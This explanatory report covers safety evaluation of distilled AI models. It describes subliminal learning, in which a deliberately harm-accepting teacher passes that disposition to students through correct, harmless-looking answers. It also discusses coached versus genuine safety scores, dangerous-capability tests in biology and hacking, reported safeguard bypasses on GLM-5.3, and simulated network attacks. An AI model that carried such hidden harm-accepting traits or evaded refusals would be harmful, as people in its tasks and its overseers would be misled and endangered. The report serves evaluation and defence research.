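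According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. It occurs whether the teacher got its trait from an instruction or from fine-tuning. Later work, summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), offers the explanation that the instruction has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. A vector that represents cats in one model need not do so in another, which would explain why a shared origin matters.

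The implications for ordinary distillation are less clear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, as its title indicates, attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* questions whether a student that names the owl has acquired the teacher's fondness for owls or has only become more likely to produce the word. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a check for the exact trait could miss a change.

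Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came closer to ordinary practice. They trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model either to accept harm to people or to avoid it when avoiding it conflicted with a business goal. Each copy then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers, which included no harmful requests or refusals. They used these answers to train three smaller student models, none of which shared the teacher's base model. The table compares students of the unaltered teacher with students of the harm-accepting one.

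| Student | Teacher | Avoids harm in business scenarios | The same, after preference training | Complies with harmful requests (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unaltered | 45.6% | 52.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% | 20.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Unaltered | 44.7% | 72.5% | 9.0% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% | 7.0% |

The last column covers the students before preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. The students of the harm-accepting teacher looked no worse than the others on HarmBench, a standard test of refusals, but were clearly worse in the scenarios. Preference training narrowed the difference for Granite but didn't remove it for either model.

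Part of the trait passed from teacher to student through a few ordinary words. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have produced different next tokens, often a word such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training cut the difference between the two teachers' students from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen. Leaving out the same number of random positions had no such effect. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the trait.

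The result has limits. Tang and Yen made their teachers differ on purpose. The effect was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, and almost absent in Granite. They also trained small sets of added parameters, so the doubt about LoRA applies here too. But the students behaved differently even though every answer in the data was correct and looked harmless. That one counterexample is enough to show that inspecting training data can't guarantee how a student will behave, though it can find harmful content. A developer has to test the student, and has good reason to test the teacher as well.

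### What an unannounced test would show

A student model's high safety score may come from coaching or from a genuine disposition to avoid harm. We should expect different results in the two cases when an evaluator tests the model on material that its developer didn't know about.

| Unannounced test | Coached score | Genuine disposition |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts in the public test's style | High | High |
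| Harmful requests in other wording or another language | Lower | High, if the model understands them |
| Harmless requests with alarming words | Many refusals | Few refusals |
| Choices between a goal and someone's safety during a task | No better than before coaching | Avoids harm |

New prompts in the old style can't separate genuine capability from teaching to the test, for the same reason that the parallel form couldn't in the school study by Koretz and colleagues. Comparing responses to related requests is more informative. If a student model refuses a harmful request in Swahili, the evaluator can ask a harmless question on the same subject in Swahili to see whether the model understood. Evaluators can also reword one harmless request several ways and count how often the decision changes, as *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) proposes. A student that responds to intent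 should rarely change its decision when only the wording changes.

Each prompt needs several attempts because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. If a model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time, a single attempt will usually look safe, but the chance of at least one unsafe answer in eight attempts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A single unsafe answer can also be unrepresentative. Pathmanathan and Huang found many prompts on which a student failed once but answered safely in more than half of eight attempts.

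Scores are less certain for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the correlation between two automated judges was 0.99 for needless refusals but only 0.36 for harmful compliance in borderline answers. Such answers may open with a warning and then give partial help. A student model that has copied its teacher's cautious tone but not its judgement would produce many of them, so people should read a sample before anyone relies on the score.

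## Dangerous-capability scores of distilled models

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can give serious help with causing harm, for example in biology or hacking. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Readers check mathematics benchmarks for inflated scores because developers want high ones. A low score is more convenient for the developer on a dangerous-capability test, so readers should also ask whether it is too low.

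### Two errors and their costs

A student model trained on thousands of synthetic virology questions that resemble a public test may pass that test without being able to guide anyone through an experiment. A score can also understate capability when the test's format is unfamiliar, when the model refuses to answer, or when the evaluator tests the model as released although a user could fine-tune it. Small details of format can matter. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt format that its developer recommends.

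| Error | Usual causes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score too high | Practice on questions like the test's | Needless restrictions, a delayed release, less attention for models that are more dangerous |
| Score too low | Unfamiliar format, refusals, no fine-tuning before the test | People misuse a model that its developer thought harmless |

The second error is usually worse, especially for open-weight models. A company that discovers a mistake can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

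In an invented example, a developer adds strict safeguards to any model that scores 60% or more on a public test of laboratory troubleshooting. The reference model is the same student model trained without exercises that resemble the test.

| Invented example | Public test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 64 | 55 |
| Reference model | 50 | 49 |

The student's inflation is (64 − 55) − (50 − 49) = 8 points. Without it, the student would have scored 56% on the public test and stayed below the threshold. But the developer shouldn't drop the safeguards on this evidence, because with 1,000 questions in each test, the corrected score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The true value could easily be above 60%.

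The developer should also fine-tune the student on general laboratory material and test it again. As with equal preparation, the fine-tuning might teach the skill instead of revealing it, but that matters less here because a malicious user could do the same. If a cheap round of fine-tuning raises the score on the new test to 66%, and the material didn't resemble the test, the developer should classify the student as above the threshold.

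### What a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge measures

A multiple-choice test shows whether a model can pick out a correct fact from a short list. Part of the score comes from guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score *S* with *m* options is:

$$S = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

With four options, a score of 64% corresponds to knowing 52% of the answers and guessing the rest at random. A model that can always rule out two wrong options would get about 50% without knowing any of the answers. Zhou and colleagues rate how guessable each question is separately from the knowledge and reasoning it demands, because changing the number of options changes a question's difficulty but not those demands.

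Helping a beginner in a laboratory also means working out what went wrong from a vague description and noticing when the beginner has left something out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues point out in a 2026 study, described below, that current biology benchmarks test factual knowledge and short tasks on a computer, but not the hands-on skills that a procedure requires.

A knowledge test can also underrate a distilled model. Phi-4-reasoning kept far more of its teacher's advantage when the prompt included reference text than when it had to answer from memory. If hazardous knowledge follows the same pattern, a student could do badly on a closed-book test and still be useful to someone who gives it the right papers. Evaluators should therefore test distilled models with and without reference documents.

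Tests of whether a model complies with dangerous requests do not measure its dangerous capability. For example, CAISI's biology safeguards test scores how often and in how much detail a model answers sensitive questions, but not whether the answers are correct. A student model that copied its teacher's confident style but little of its knowledge could still get an alarming score.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

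*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) checked what high benchmark scores mean in practice. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). They chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their scores on biology benchmarks, and had them run without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

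Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants got safety training but no technical instruction, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

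Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The main result is too imprecise to show that the models gave no help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but with the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with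 a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, but it fits the extra progress on individual steps.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why strong benchmark results didn't lead to more success. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which counts against the idea that more use alone would have helped.

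The trial tested leading models of mid-2025 rather than distilled students, so it didn't measure how much synthetic data inflates scores. It shows that even a score that isn't inflated can be a poor predictor of how much a model helps people in practice. Running a similar trial for every new student model would be impractical, because researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to detect a rise in success from 5% to 10% with 80% power.

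### Official tests of open-weight models

Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested the leading Chinese open-weight models since 2025. Their assessments can show whether developers' published results hold up. They don't establish how much synthetic text or distillation went into the models, so they can't attribute a shortfall from those results to distillation.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the clearest discrepancy. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models released about two months before it, whereas CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, released about eight months before it. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and a smaller OpenAI model.

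| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 90 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44 | 60 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | No result |

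DeepSeek's model is close to Opus on the first three tests and well behind on the private ones, but the comparison with GPT-5.4 mini makes it doubtful that inflation is the reason. If PortBench serves as the new test for SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek's inflation is 11 points with Opus as the reference model and −2 with GPT-5.4 mini. The two tests have different tasks and were not matched for difficulty, so neither figure is a real estimate of inflation. DeepSeek's model may trail Opus by more on PortBench because that test separates strong models from weaker ones better.

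The hacking test is public too, and DeepSeek's model does badly on it. DeepSeek's own report didn't include that test, PortBench or the abstract puzzles. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so part of the difference between two months and eight may come from which scores DeepSeek chose to publish. Faulty settings are an unlikely cause, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

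The figure of eight months also hides how uneven the model is. CAISI converts results on many tests into one ability per model with this formula:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that model *i* solves task *j*, θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. The formula assumes that a model with more ability is better at every task. DeepSeek's model beat Opus in mathematics but trailed it by 14 points in hacking, so a single ability score overstates its hacking skill and understates its mathematical skill. When deciding whether a model is dangerous, its score in the dangerous subject is more useful than its average.

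In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British AI Security Institute tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks of its own, and the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6. CAISI had reached the same conclusion from public benchmarks, so there is little sign that GLM-5.2's public hacking scores were inflated. Its coding scores held up less well. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

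GLM-5.2 did worse on AISI's longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where it only matched the older Opus 4.5. A long test can make a small weakness look large. If a model succeeds at each step 98% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes all 32 steps in 52% of attempts. At 95% per step, it does so in 19%. An attacker who can step in when the model gets stuck may get much further than the model does alone.

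*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same simulated network. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which matters despite the average of 17 because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes distillation as a possible reason for the weak results. The assessment doesn't cover how Moonshot trained the model, so it neither supports nor contradicts this explanation.

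By autumn, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in several hacking tests. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

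All these results may be somewhat low. AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune the tests to bring out the models' best performance. CAISI didn't test versions with the trained-in refusals removed, though GLM-5.2 never refused during the ten exploit-writing tasks that were checked for refusals.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of attack material

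If practice on test-like material can raise a score more than it raises the underlying ability, removing that material can lower the score more than it lowers the ability. This may have happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

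Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. With the attack material included, that training would have raised the hacking score by 57.5 points. Removing the material reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The reduction is about a quarter on the log-odds scale used in CAISI's formula, which allows for scores near the top of the range. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the material Moonshot removed. It may have come from general programming training, or from exercises close to hacking in the remaining data.

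The 9.5-point difference could mean that the model has lost knowledge of certain attack methods. It could also mean that the model was trained less on the kind of task in the test and could still carry out the same attacks in another setting. Or the difference could be due to chance. If the test had 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points.

In December 2026 the British institute AISI published results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the released model matched a closed Anthropic model from June, though neither completed the hardest network. Because the networks were new, Moonshot is unlikely to have trained K3.1 Pro on them, so the result is good evidence that the model kept a great deal of hacking ability. It doesn't show how much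 ability removing the attack material took away, because AISI compared K3.1 Pro with another company's model rather than with a version of K3.1 Pro trained on that material.

Moonshot could settle the question by giving both versions the same further tests.

| Further test of both versions | If the removal reduced ability | If it mainly reduced practice |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks in an unfamiliar format | The gap remains | The gap mostly disappears |
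| The original test, after brief practice with its format on harmless tasks | The gap remains | The gap mostly disappears |

Outsiders have only the released version, but they can fine-tune it on ordinary security exercises and measure how much data it needs to return to about 90% on new tasks. That amount matters more for judging the risk of misuse than why the score dropped. If a few hours of fine-tuning restore the score, removing the material gave little protection.

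### Whether a teacher's evaluation covers its student

A full dangerous-capability evaluation is slow and expensive, so a developer may want to rely on the teacher's evaluation instead of testing the student. The argument for this is that a smaller model trained on a teacher's output is usually less capable than the teacher. If experts judged the teacher unable to help with a biological weapon, the student probably can't help with one either.

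The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk by comparing it with a reference model already considered safe. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and must know of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk.

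The code also requires the developer to know the reference model well. A company that distils its own model can meet this condition, but one that trains on text from a rival's model usually can't, because it doesn't know enough about how that model works or what safeguards it has.

The benchmark condition is the weakest part of the rule for distilled models. A student can score below its teacher on a quick test and still reason nearly as well when someone supplies the facts. The student's original model may also have learned hazardous material in pretraining, and the teacher's reasoning could help the student use that material in ways neither model could before.

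A teacher's evaluation is even less useful as evidence of how the student behaves, because distillation can weaken refusals or pass on traits that a standard refusal test misses. A developer who ran only that test would not know of any difference between the two models, and so could believe that the condition in the code was met.

The teacher and student may also have different safeguards. A company can judge a teacher safe because filters block dangerous requests, then release the student's parameters without filters. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the point that safeguards can differ doesn't depend on their figures. The code would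 count releasing the student without the teacher's filters as a difference in safeguards, so a strict reading would rule out reusing the teacher's evaluation.

Developers' own frameworks have used looser triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered distilled models when they showed unexpectedly significant increases in capability. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment when automated tests in risky subjects showed a model to be notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. Testing in the risky subjects suits distilled models better than waiting for an unexpected gain, because a student can improve in one subject while its general scores hardly change. But both rules depend on a rise in capability, so neither would catch a student that is no more capable than its teacher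 but refuses less often.

A teacher's evaluation still helps the developer choose which tests the student needs. If the teacher was far below a threshold even after fine-tuning and with documents supplied, a short set of the same tests may be enough to assess the student's capability. If the teacher was close to the threshold, the student needs its own full evaluation, including fine-tuning. In both cases the developer has to test the student's refusals and conduct directly.
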